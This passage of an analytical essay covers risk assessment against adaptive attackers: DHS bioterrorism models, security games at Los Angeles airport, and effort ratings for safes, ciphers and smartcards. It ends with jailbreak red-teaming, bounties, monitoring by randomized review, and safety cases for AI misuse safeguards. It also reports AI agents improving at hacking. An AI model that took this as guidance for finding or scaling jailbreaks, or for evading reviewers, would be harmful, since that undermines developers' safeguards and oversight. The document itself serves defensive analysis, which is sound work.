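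The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008 at DHS's request. A chapter of its report, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes a tree of 17 steps, which DHS worked through for each of 28 biological agents. The authorities might stop or detect the attack at five of the steps. The other 12 are the attacker's choices, such as how often to attack, what to target and how to release the agent. Experts, most of them from DHS's contractor Battelle, estimated a probability for every option. DHS then multiplied the probability of each path by the deaths it would cause, and ranked the agents by their totals.

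The reviewers objected that attackers don't choose at random. In DHS's model, the chance that terrorists would pick an agent didn't depend on how many people it would kill. If scientists found an agent to be ten times as deadly as they had thought, the model would predict ten times as many deaths per attack but the same number of attacks. The experts also fixed the probabilities in advance, although terrorists can watch US defenses and change their plans.

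DHS also assumed a constant rate of attacks. The reviewers thought that any detected attack, successful or not, would change every probability in the tree, so DHS would have to estimate them all again. The model would therefore stop being valid as soon as there was an attack to provide data for it.

They also found plain mistakes. To allow for repeat attacks, DHS needed the expected length of a series of attacks that continues until the authorities stop it. If each further attack has a 90% chance of getting through, the expected length is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 attacks. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and its proposed replacement gave 91. Errors like these are easy to correct and don't affect whether attackers' choices can have probabilities.

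The National Academies chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* advises DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it has fixed the assessment's faults. The reviewers wanted the probabilities of terrorists' choices to be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs. Analysts would describe terrorists' goals and capabilities, then work out which attack would best serve those goals.

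Five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) suggest in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that before September 11, 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as a weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because any precisely described attack is improbable and an event tree adds up the risks of all the paths. But the multiplication does mislead if experts judge each choice separately and miss how attractive the combination is to an attacker.

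### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many estimates of terrorism risk use a shorter formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The formula for the misuse rate of an AI model has the same form. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) raises several objections to the risk formula. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), these include that the numbers are subjective, that the formula doesn't allow for adaptive attackers, and that the three factors depend on one another.

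Suppose a building's guards are away half the time. Attacks always succeed when they are away and always fail when they are there, so tests on random days put the vulnerability at 50%. If the chance of an attack this year is 10%, the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful one. But an attacker who watches the building will strike when the guards are away, so the true chance is 10%. A second building with the same chance of attack and a constant vulnerability of 60% has a 6% chance of a successful attack. The formula therefore ranks the second building as more dangerous, even though an attack on the first is more likely to succeed.

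The formula would be correct if vulnerability meant the success rate of the attacks that actually happen, but that rate depends on the attacker as well as the defenses. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100% each day. An attacker who waits for at least 50% attacks every two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. Against the same defenses, an attacker who waits for at least 90% attacks every ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time.

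### What the attacker knows

An attacker who sees an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attack ranked first will therefore never happen, whatever order the experts choose. A different attacker might choose the attack ranked first, and then a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

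Keeping the ranking secret would prevent this, but the attacker may still know things that the analysts don't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defense, either plan would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

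Plan B is the attacker's better choice, so under a standard analysis the defender should spend everything on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths for this case, and for an attacker who can investigate both plans and picks A if both would work.

| Defense | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
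|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The best defense depends on what the attacker can find out, which nobody can infer from the 30% and 60% figures. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense whose worst case is least bad, which here means splitting the money.

They also argue that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker then gives up if neither would work. But by their own numbers, this raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt succeeds. An AI developer would make the same mistake by treating a fall in jailbreak attempts as a fall in misuse.

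Having a long record of attacks doesn't necessarily help. Brown and Cox invented this one, in which some attackers are well trained and the rest are not:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for each group, but type A succeeded about four times as often overall because the elite attackers nearly always used it. An analyst who can't tell the two groups apart sees only the bottom row, and concludes that type A is more dangerous. If the defender strengthens the defenses against A and everyone switches to B, the analyst expects 11% of attacks to succeed. But if each group keeps its own success rate with B, the true figure is 49%, up from 29% before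 the change.

Elite attackers might not succeed 91% of the time if they used type B routinely, since they may have saved it for 11 unusually easy occasions. Still, a developer could easily face a milder version of this problem. If specialists mostly use one kind of jailbreak and beginners another, a developer who relies on the overall success rates may fix the wrong one first.

### The case for estimating anyway

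Governments have to divide a limited budget, and any division reflects some view of which attacks are likely. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue for stating that view in numbers. They recall a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, put the chance at 65%, but State Department readers had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then found that his co-authors had agreed to the phrase with chances between 20% and 80% in mind.

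For Ezell and colleagues, a probability of attack measures how strongly an analyst believes an attack will happen, given the available evidence. It doesn't require a long record of past attacks, and it can change as evidence comes in. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a group is planning an attack, then receive a report that is three times as likely if the group is planning one as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Experts who can't give an absolute probability may still be able to judge which of two attacks is more likely, for instance by comparing how hard they are to carry out.

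Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt. They propose estimating attack probabilities under current defenses and again when the defenses change, then showing decision-makers both sets, because it is hard to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defense or changed their plans because of it. This is a good argument against relying only on the review committee's models, which assume that attackers always make the best choice for their objectives. Real groups may have habits that intelligence services know about but these models leave out.

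The case of plans A and B doesn't rule out using probabilities either. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker can investigate B can assign a probability to that. Spending everything on B leads to fewer expected deaths if this probability is below about 63%, and splitting the money is better if it is higher. The standard analysis went wrong because it didn't consider whether the attacker could investigate B.

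*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a letter from Ezell, objects that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. It also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that expert forecasts of political events and conflicts tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Tetlock's research is a reason to test experts' forecasts before relying on them, but it doesn't show that analysts who follow a particular terrorist group know nothing useful about it.

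Forecasts based on past data can look better than they are. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Simple models that relied on whether a conflict was already under way came close to the target of 80% accuracy. A model that uses only this information misses the start and end of every conflict. If a country has 40 quarters of peace, 20 of war and 40 more of peace, predicting "the same as last quarter" is right 97 times out of 99, but it is wrong when the war starts and when it ends, which is when a warning would have helped.

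Despite the criticism, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework". The function need not be a simple product, so it can account for links between the factors that multiplication misses.

The difficult part of Ezell and colleagues' proposal is re-estimating the probabilities. A government choosing among ten possible defenses needs to know how attackers would respond to each before it builds any. Past attacks were responses to the old defenses, so somebody has to work out what attackers would do against the new ones.

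### One guard and two targets

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favors a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses a defense based on those predictions.

Suppose one guard can protect one of two targets. A successful attack causes the defender a loss of 10 at the first target and 6 at the second, while an attack on the guarded target fails and causes no loss. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and every past attack has been on the first target. A defender who relied on that record would always guard the first target. The attacker would then attack the second, causing a loss of 6.

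Now let the guard spend a share p of the time at the first target, chosen at random. The expected loss is 10(1 − p) from an attack on the first target and 6p from an attack on the second. These are equal when

10(1 − p) = 6p

so p = 10/16, or 62.5%. Both targets are then equally attractive, and the expected loss is 3.75. Any other value of p makes one of the targets a better choice for the attacker and raises the loss.

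The guard also has to be unpredictable. A guard who repeatedly spends five days at the first target and then three at the second is still at the first 62.5% of the time. But an attacker who learns the schedule can hit the first target on a day when the guard is at the second, causing a loss of 10.

Once the guard follows the random schedule, new attacks are a poor reason to change it. The attacker does equally well at either target and might pick the first one ten times in a row out of habit. If the defender then raised p to 80%, the attacker could switch to the second target, which would raise the expected loss to 4.8.

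The defender can do all this without knowing how likely an attack on either target is. The attacker's values don't matter either, since the expected loss is 3.75 whichever target the attacker picks. As the National Academies note about such models, a defender who plans for an attacker trying to do the most damage does better if the attacker has a different goal. But 3.75 is the expected loss per attack, and the model can't predict how many attacks there will be.

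### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a more elaborate version of this game since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. It assumes that attackers have watched long enough to know how often the police cover each place, but can't know where the police will be on a given day. ARMOR calculates the best probabilities for the police, then uses them to draw each schedule at random. With two checkpoints for three roads, it might cover the two most important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

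The police face several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-funded terrorists. For each type, ARMOR needs a probability and values for what the attacker would gain and the police would lose from each possible attack. Taylor and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop ARMOR, explain that experts estimate these values.

Their evidence that ARMOR works comes mostly from models and laboratory tests. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. This comparison is partly circular, because the same assumed values determined both the schedule and its score. The laboratory experiments were a more independent test, though the paid volunteers may not have behaved as terrorists would. The volunteers tried to take treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules. ARMOR's schedules beat equal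 probabilities in every condition, whether or not the volunteers could observe the pirates' strategy.

The airport itself provides little evidence of whether randomizing checkpoints helped. In January 2009, police found guns in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, but nobody knows how many weapons got past them or how many the old schedule would have caught. The police had also increased from one checkpoint a day to several because their budget had grown, so even a clear rise in seizures would not prove that randomizing helped. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would be a better test, but Taylor and colleagues consider that impractical at best and possibly unethical.

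They can't measure deterrence either, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. An attacker who gave up on the airport and struck elsewhere would count as a success for the airport, even though the attack was only displaced, as when hijackers turned to kidnapping. The most convincing argument for ARMOR is that it replaced a system in which the police rotated a single checkpoint in a fixed order, which anyone could learn by watching.

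An AI developer with few reviewers could similarly randomize which conversations they read, with more weight on the most dangerous subjects. But random checks work much better when getting caught has serious consequences, and someone who loses only a free account can open another and try again. If the guard is at the first target 62.5% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts there will succeed 85% of the time.

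### Deriving the probability from the attacker's aims

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed a method that keeps probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker. Banks had served on the committee that reviewed DHS's assessment. Standard game theory assumes that the two sides share a good deal of knowledge about each other's aims. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead uses probability distributions to describe what the attacker might want, believe and be able to do.

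A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions, finds the best attack for that attacker, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of each attack is the share of draws in which it was the best one. The defender does this for each possible defense and chooses the defense with the best expected result.

In the guard example, suppose the attacker values the first target at 10. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values the second, and treats every value v from 0 to 10 as equally likely. The attacker will choose the second target if vp is greater than 10(1 − p).

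| Guard's time at first target | Probability that the attacker chooses the second | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5.00 |
| 62.5% | 40% | 3.75 |
| 67% | 51% | 3.67 |
| 80% | 75% | 4.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 6.00 |

The probability of an attack on the second target now depends on the defense, so no single figure from past attacks could replace the middle column. The best share is about 67%, but it hardly improves on the 3.75 from the simpler game, because the defender knows so little about the attacker.

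Past attacks can help narrow down how much the attacker values each target. If the first target was worth 10 to the attacker, who chose it knowing that the guard was there 70% of the time, the second was worth at most 10 × 0.3/0.7, or about 4.3. The defender learns much less from that attack about where the attacker will strike once the guard's schedule changes.

Suppose such evidence convinces the defender that v is between 0 and 4. The guard should then spend about 74% of the time at the first target, which cuts the expected loss to 2.82. But if the attacker values the second target at 6, the attacker will strike there and the expected loss will be 4.44. The defender would have done better to ignore the evidence and accept an expected loss of 3.75.

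Security games like ARMOR are open to the same kind of error. Taylor and colleagues report that quadrupling the police's assumed losses barely changed ARMOR's checkpoint strategy, but warn that other changes to the assumed values could change the schedule completely. Adversarial risk analysis at least requires the defender to state the uncertainty about the attacker's values, though someone still has to choose the distributions.

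The problem gets harder if neither side can see the other's choice. The defender must then estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest ending this chain of estimates when the defender has no further information to add.

Both methods also require a list of the attacker's options. Suppose there is a third target, worth 5 to both sides, that the defender hasn't thought of. The attacker will go there and the loss will be 5, even if the defender has carefully divided the guard's time between the other two. If the defender had known about the third target, the guard could have spent 57% of the time at the first, 29% at the second and 14% at the third, for an expected loss of 4.29. An AI developer may know quite well what attackers want but can never have a complete list of the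 jailbreaks they could use.

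## What does security engineering measure instead of failure frequency?

Security engineers can't list every possible attack either, so they rarely try to predict how often a protection will fail. Instead, they describe an attacker and estimate how much time, money, skill or equipment that attacker would need to get through. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed using this "effort to breach" in place of time as the measure. A manufacturer of safes can measure it without knowing how many burglars there are or what they will do next.

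### Minutes with a drill

Testers rate safes by breaking into them. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the European standard, EN 1143-1, which gives each attack a score in resistance units:

V = (t × c) + B

Here t is the number of minutes the testers spend using tools, c is the highest coefficient of any tool they use, and B is the sum of the tools' basic values. A tool has a higher coefficient if it makes noise, smoke or anything else that could get a burglar caught. Its basic value reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry to the site and use well.

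A powerful electric hammer has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. If testers get into a safe after 10 minutes of hammering, the score is 10 × 10 + 25 = 125, ignoring a few units for the chisel. That is enough for grade III, which requires 120 units for complete access, but not for grade IV, which requires 180. A small hand saw has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of zero, so 25 minutes of sawing would also score 125.

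American classes state the time and the tools more directly. UL (2009), a US testing organization, lists classes from TL-15, for tools only, to TXTL-60X6, for tools, torches and explosives. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains that in the TL-15 test, two skilled attackers have 15 minutes to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while they use their tools.

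A rating in minutes is most useful when someone will respond to an alarm. If guards arrive 12 minutes after it goes off, a safe that takes 15 minutes to break into should be enough, and the owner doesn't have to estimate how often burglars will come. Real burglaries also tend to take considerably longer than tests. But the European test excludes lock-picking, since locks have their own standard, and neither test covers a burglar who bribes an employee for the combination. The rating also depends on the testers' skill.

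### Doubling the work with each bit

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who tries them in random order will find the right one after about half of them on average. Each extra bit therefore doubles the work. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find a 128-bit key.

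Cryptographers rate a cipher by the amount of computation in the best attack they know, which may be faster than trying every key. The number of keys is known exactly, but nobody can rule out a better attack. When the US standards agency NIST was choosing a new cipher in the late 1990s, the designers of one candidate, DFC, proved that it resisted certain attacks under a particular mathematical model. *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST's review of the candidates, describes how other researchers then used attacks outside that model against simplified versions of DFC.

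Proofs about software have the same limitation. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and proved, among other things, that it kept data confidential. Four years later, researchers discovered the Spectre attack, which uses tiny differences in processor timing to work out secrets. The proof hadn't covered timing. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot argue more generally that only observation can show how well a mathematical model fits the real world.

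### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, covers attacks whose difficulty can't be measured by counting keys. Its handbook for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), lists five factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise it needs, the knowledge of the product it needs, the access to the product it needs, and the equipment it needs. Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up to get the "attack potential" an attacker must have. The handbook also discusses motivation, but warns that the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from it unless motivation is extremely high or absent.

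The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes a version for smartcards, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). It scores finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card using instructions. Suppose an expert needs six weeks, 20 cards and some confidential documents to work out how to extract a card's secret key. A competent technician following the expert's instructions then needs a few days and a handful of cards. Both use specialized laboratory equipment.

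| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the card | 2 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Number of cards | 1 (under 30) | 0 (under 10) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialized) | 4 (specialized) |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The total score is 26. Scores from 25 to 30 mean that the card resists attackers with "Moderate" attack potential, and it would need at least 31 to count as resisting those with "High" potential. If the expert had instead extracted a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack would add no points, and the total would drop to 16, which is only enough for "Basic".

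The point values are a matter of judgment. Common Criteria describes its own as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. Adding the two phases together also hides how the difficulty is split between them. Suppose a team of experts in different fields needs five months, 50 cards, sensitive documents and custom-built equipment to break another card for the first time. That phase scores 24. If anyone with standard equipment can then repeat the attack within an hour, the second phase adds 2, so this card also scores 26. But once instructions for both attacks are public, the second card is far easier to break.

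ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, though it acknowledges that rival criminal groups might not. This assumption is a sensible worst case for jailbreaks too, since people share them. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". It also treats remote attacks on connected devices as a much greater concern than physical ones.

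### Describing the attacker

Some standards start from the attacker and leave engineers to work out what protection is needed. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
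| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Engineers divide a plant into zones and choose a target security level for each. They can set different levels for different kinds of protection. A zone that controls a boiler might need level 3 for deciding who can log in, but only level 1 for keeping its temperature readings confidential.

The top level of the safety standard IEC 61508 means less than one failure in 10,000 demands. Level 4 of IEC 62443, a security standard from the same organization, has no such number, and nobody can convert it into one without knowing who will attack. In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) compared IEC 61508 with two security standards, one of them Common Criteria, and found that the security standards set no universal level of acceptable risk. They add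 that engineers expect a safety argument to stay valid until the system or its use changes significantly, while a security argument has to allow for faster change.

Nuclear regulators define the attacker in more detail, using a design basis threat that describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their weapons, training and possible help from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version includes well-trained teams with automatic weapons and explosives, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the number of attackers and other details secret.

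The commission also stages mock attacks at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. These can show that a plant's guards would lose to the attackers described in the design basis threat, but not that real attackers will be no stronger. US rules do not require plant operators to defend against attacks by enemy states, which are the government's responsibility. The design basis threat therefore also determines who has to pay for which protection, which gives operators a reason to want it to describe weaker attackers. While revising the threat after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the commission asked the nuclear industry to comment on a draft. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that this made some changes appear to reflect what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than what terrorists might do.

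### What a flaw sells for

Markets can put a price on the effort needed to breach a system, so a panel of evaluators isn't required. Many software companies pay outsiders a reward, or bounty, for reporting flaws, and brokers buy exploits and sell them to governments. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using such prices to measure security. Suppose a company offers $50,000 for a serious flaw, gets no reports, and raises the offer until somebody claims it at $60,000. Finding a flaw then probably costs around $60,000, at least for people who saw the offer.

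A claimed reward is better evidence of what a flaw costs than an unclaimed one. If somebody sells a flaw for $60,000, an attacker with that much money could have bought it too. If nobody claims the reward, the flaws may be hard to find, but the best researchers may also have been busy or had a better offer. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A criminal group that expected to make $100,000 from such a jailbreak would have had little reason to report it.

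Prices also depend on demand. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for the most valuable kind of Android exploit, compared with $2 million for the iPhone equivalent, and its founder said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market. Android may have become harder to attack, or buyers may have wanted Android exploits more. A broker's price is also a poor guide to the cost per victim, because a government that pays $2 million for an exploit and uses it on 1,000 phones pays $2,000 per phone.

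Prices are useful because they can change quickly. If the going rate for a universal jailbreak fell from $50,000 to $5,000 in a month, a developer would have good reason to investigate, even before any misuse appeared in its logs. A steady price would be less informative, because rising demand could offset the effect of jailbreaks becoming easier to find.

### When the effort needed falls

Every effort rating describes what an attack costs at a particular time. The US government adopted the DES cipher, which has a 56-bit key, as a standard in 1977. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would take three and a half hours on average. Neither machine was built, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights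 group, built its own for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would have taken nine days.

This decline was foreseeable because the number of keys was fixed while the price of computing had been falling fairly steadily for decades. If that price halves every 18 months, a cipher loses the equivalent of one bit every 18 months, or about 13 bits in 20 years. In 1996 seven cryptographers reasoned this way and recommended keys of at least 75 bits for current use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a DES key, so at the same pace it would take 108 years for the cost of searching for one to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1998. Cryptographers can plan for cheaper computers in this way, though a mathematician could find a shortcut sooner.

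AI can reduce both the price of each step in an attack and the number of steps a person has to work out. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, describes how researchers at Princeton improved an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over its starting level. The computing cost less than $36, for eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. They tried five methods:

- running the same task several times
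- giving the agent more steps
- rewriting its instructions after failures
- training it on its own successes
- changing how it planned its work and used its tools

Rewriting the agent's instructions showed the most potential for increasing the risk. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent can usually tell whether it has broken in, so it can learn from each attempt without a human judge. The $36 doesn't account for the skill needed to set up the experiment, and the exercises were much simpler than attacks on defended companies. Even so, testing a computer system against an AI agent as released measures only what attackers can do on the day the agent is released.

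The pace at which AI models improve at hacking is hard to predict. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take human experts. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

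Suppose a company decided in November 2025 that its defenses would last until AI models could complete tasks eight times as long. That takes three doublings, so the company would have expected its defenses to last two years. At 4.7 months per doubling, they would last about 14 months, and the newer models suggest less. The February estimate had looked fairly solid, because leaving out any one model only moved it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows whether the trend depends on a single past model, but can't show whether future models will follow it.

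UK AISI's test also became so easy that it couldn't measure how far the newer models had advanced. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Progress didn't always require a new model. In 3 of 10 attempts, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

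In the smartcard example, the score would fall by 3 points if AI let a merely proficient person find the attack that used to need an expert, and by another 3 if it also cut the time from six weeks to a few days. The total would drop from 26 to 20, and the card would be rated as resisting only Basic attackers instead of Moderate ones, although nobody had changed the card. ENISA already allows for some decline of this kind. After a date set by the certification bodies, evaluators no longer give points for the time and expertise that went into developing a new type of attack. But the bodies can set that date only once they know about the technique.

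### Why defenses pile up

A breach proves that a system was insecure, but a system that has never been breached may still be insecure. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* how this affects decisions about which defenses to keep.

A single successful jailbreak would disprove a developer's claim that a classifier is sufficient to stop jailbreaks. To disprove the claim that the classifier is necessary, meaning that any model without it is insecure, somebody would have to find a model that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a model is secure. A year without a breach isn't enough, because the breach may not have happened yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, and even that doesn't disprove the claim that such passwords are insecure.

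New evidence can therefore justify adding a defense but never removing one, so the burden on users grows. Experts advise people to choose a different random password for each account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and fairly modest 40-bit passwords would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. AI developers who keep adding safeguards face a similar problem, since a stack like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed tested can refuse most harmless requests.

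The weaker claim that a defense improves security is also hard to disprove. If people with and without the defense suffer equally few breaches, its supporters can say that it is a backup for when other defenses fail, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Any of these could be true. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably need to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference.

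Herley proposes stating in advance when a defense should make an observable difference, and effort ratings make this possible. A developer could claim that a classifier adds at least five hours to the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, then have similar experts attack the model with and without the classifier. If the times are about the same, the developer has a reason to remove it. If several safeguards each add some time, the developer can compare the time each one adds with the number of harmless requests it blocks. The results apply only to attackers like the testers, though, and a classifier that doesn't slow experts down may still stop most beginners.

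This works only if the claim describes the attacker precisely. If a well-funded team breaks into a plant that meets level 3 of IEC 62443, the operator can always say that the team had more than "moderate" resources. Herley makes the same objection to claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker". A safe's rating is much harder to defend this way after a break-in, because it specifies a number of minutes and a set of tools.

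Even a precise description of attackers can be too pessimistic without anyone finding out. Herley points out that a successful attack will reveal that we wrongly assumed attackers couldn't do something, but nothing will reveal that we wrongly assumed they could. A nuclear regulator that expects 20 attackers can't learn from 30 years without an attack that 10 would have been a better assumption. An AI developer that assumes attackers will spend six months on a jailbreak has the same problem, so its budget and tolerance for inconvenience will end up limiting its defenses.

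### How many attackers can pay

To forecast breaches from an effort rating, a developer also needs to know how many people would spend that much effort. Suppose the numbers for one model are:

| Effort needed for a breach | Attackers willing to spend it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 |
| 10 hours | 300 |
| 100 hours | 20 |
| 1,000 hours | 15 |

Raising the effort from 1 hour to 10 removes 97% of potential attackers. Raising it from 100 hours to 1,000 is also a tenfold improvement, but removes only a quarter of those who are left, who are probably professionals or governments with a great deal to gain. If better AI tools cut the effort from 100 hours to 10, the number of potential attackers grows fifteenfold. Something similar happened with DES. Only governments and large companies could have afforded to break it in 1977, but a nonprofit group could break it in 1998.

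The table also assumes that each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If one of the 20 people willing to spend 100 hours publishes a universal jailbreak, all 10,000 can use it until the developer blocks it. A safeguard that takes 100 hours to defeat may therefore prevent nearly all misuse for months and then almost none for a week.

A developer can't fill in the right-hand column from its own logs. If a breach takes one hour, an attacker willing to spend 100 hours stops after the first, and looks the same in the logs as one willing to spend only two. The developer can learn how many determined attackers it has only after making the model harder to break, and by then some of them may have moved to another model.

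## How can a safety case for an AI model allow for attackers who change?

A developer can't know how many attackers would spend 100 hours on a jailbreak, but still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind would build a safety case for misuse. They acknowledge that although red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk will take more research.

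*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the expected harm will stay below a chosen threshold, even though people will find new jailbreaks after release. The argument covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts must separately rule out that the assistant adds serious risk in any other way.

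### From hours of red-teaming to yearly risk

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to ask. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

Two safeguards have to work differently in the test. Banning red teamers would keep interrupting it, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. A red teamer with a working jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update, but Clymer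 and colleagues assume that a novice can use only about three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

An "uplift model" then converts the curves into yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average harm from a successful attempt. The time someone spends on an attempt is t, f(t) is the probability density of that time across all attempts, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success.

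There are three versions of p(t): p_none if the developer doesn't release the assistant, p_pre if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and p_post if it releases the assistant with them. Experts estimate the first two, using tests of the model's capabilities for p_pre. The third comes from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

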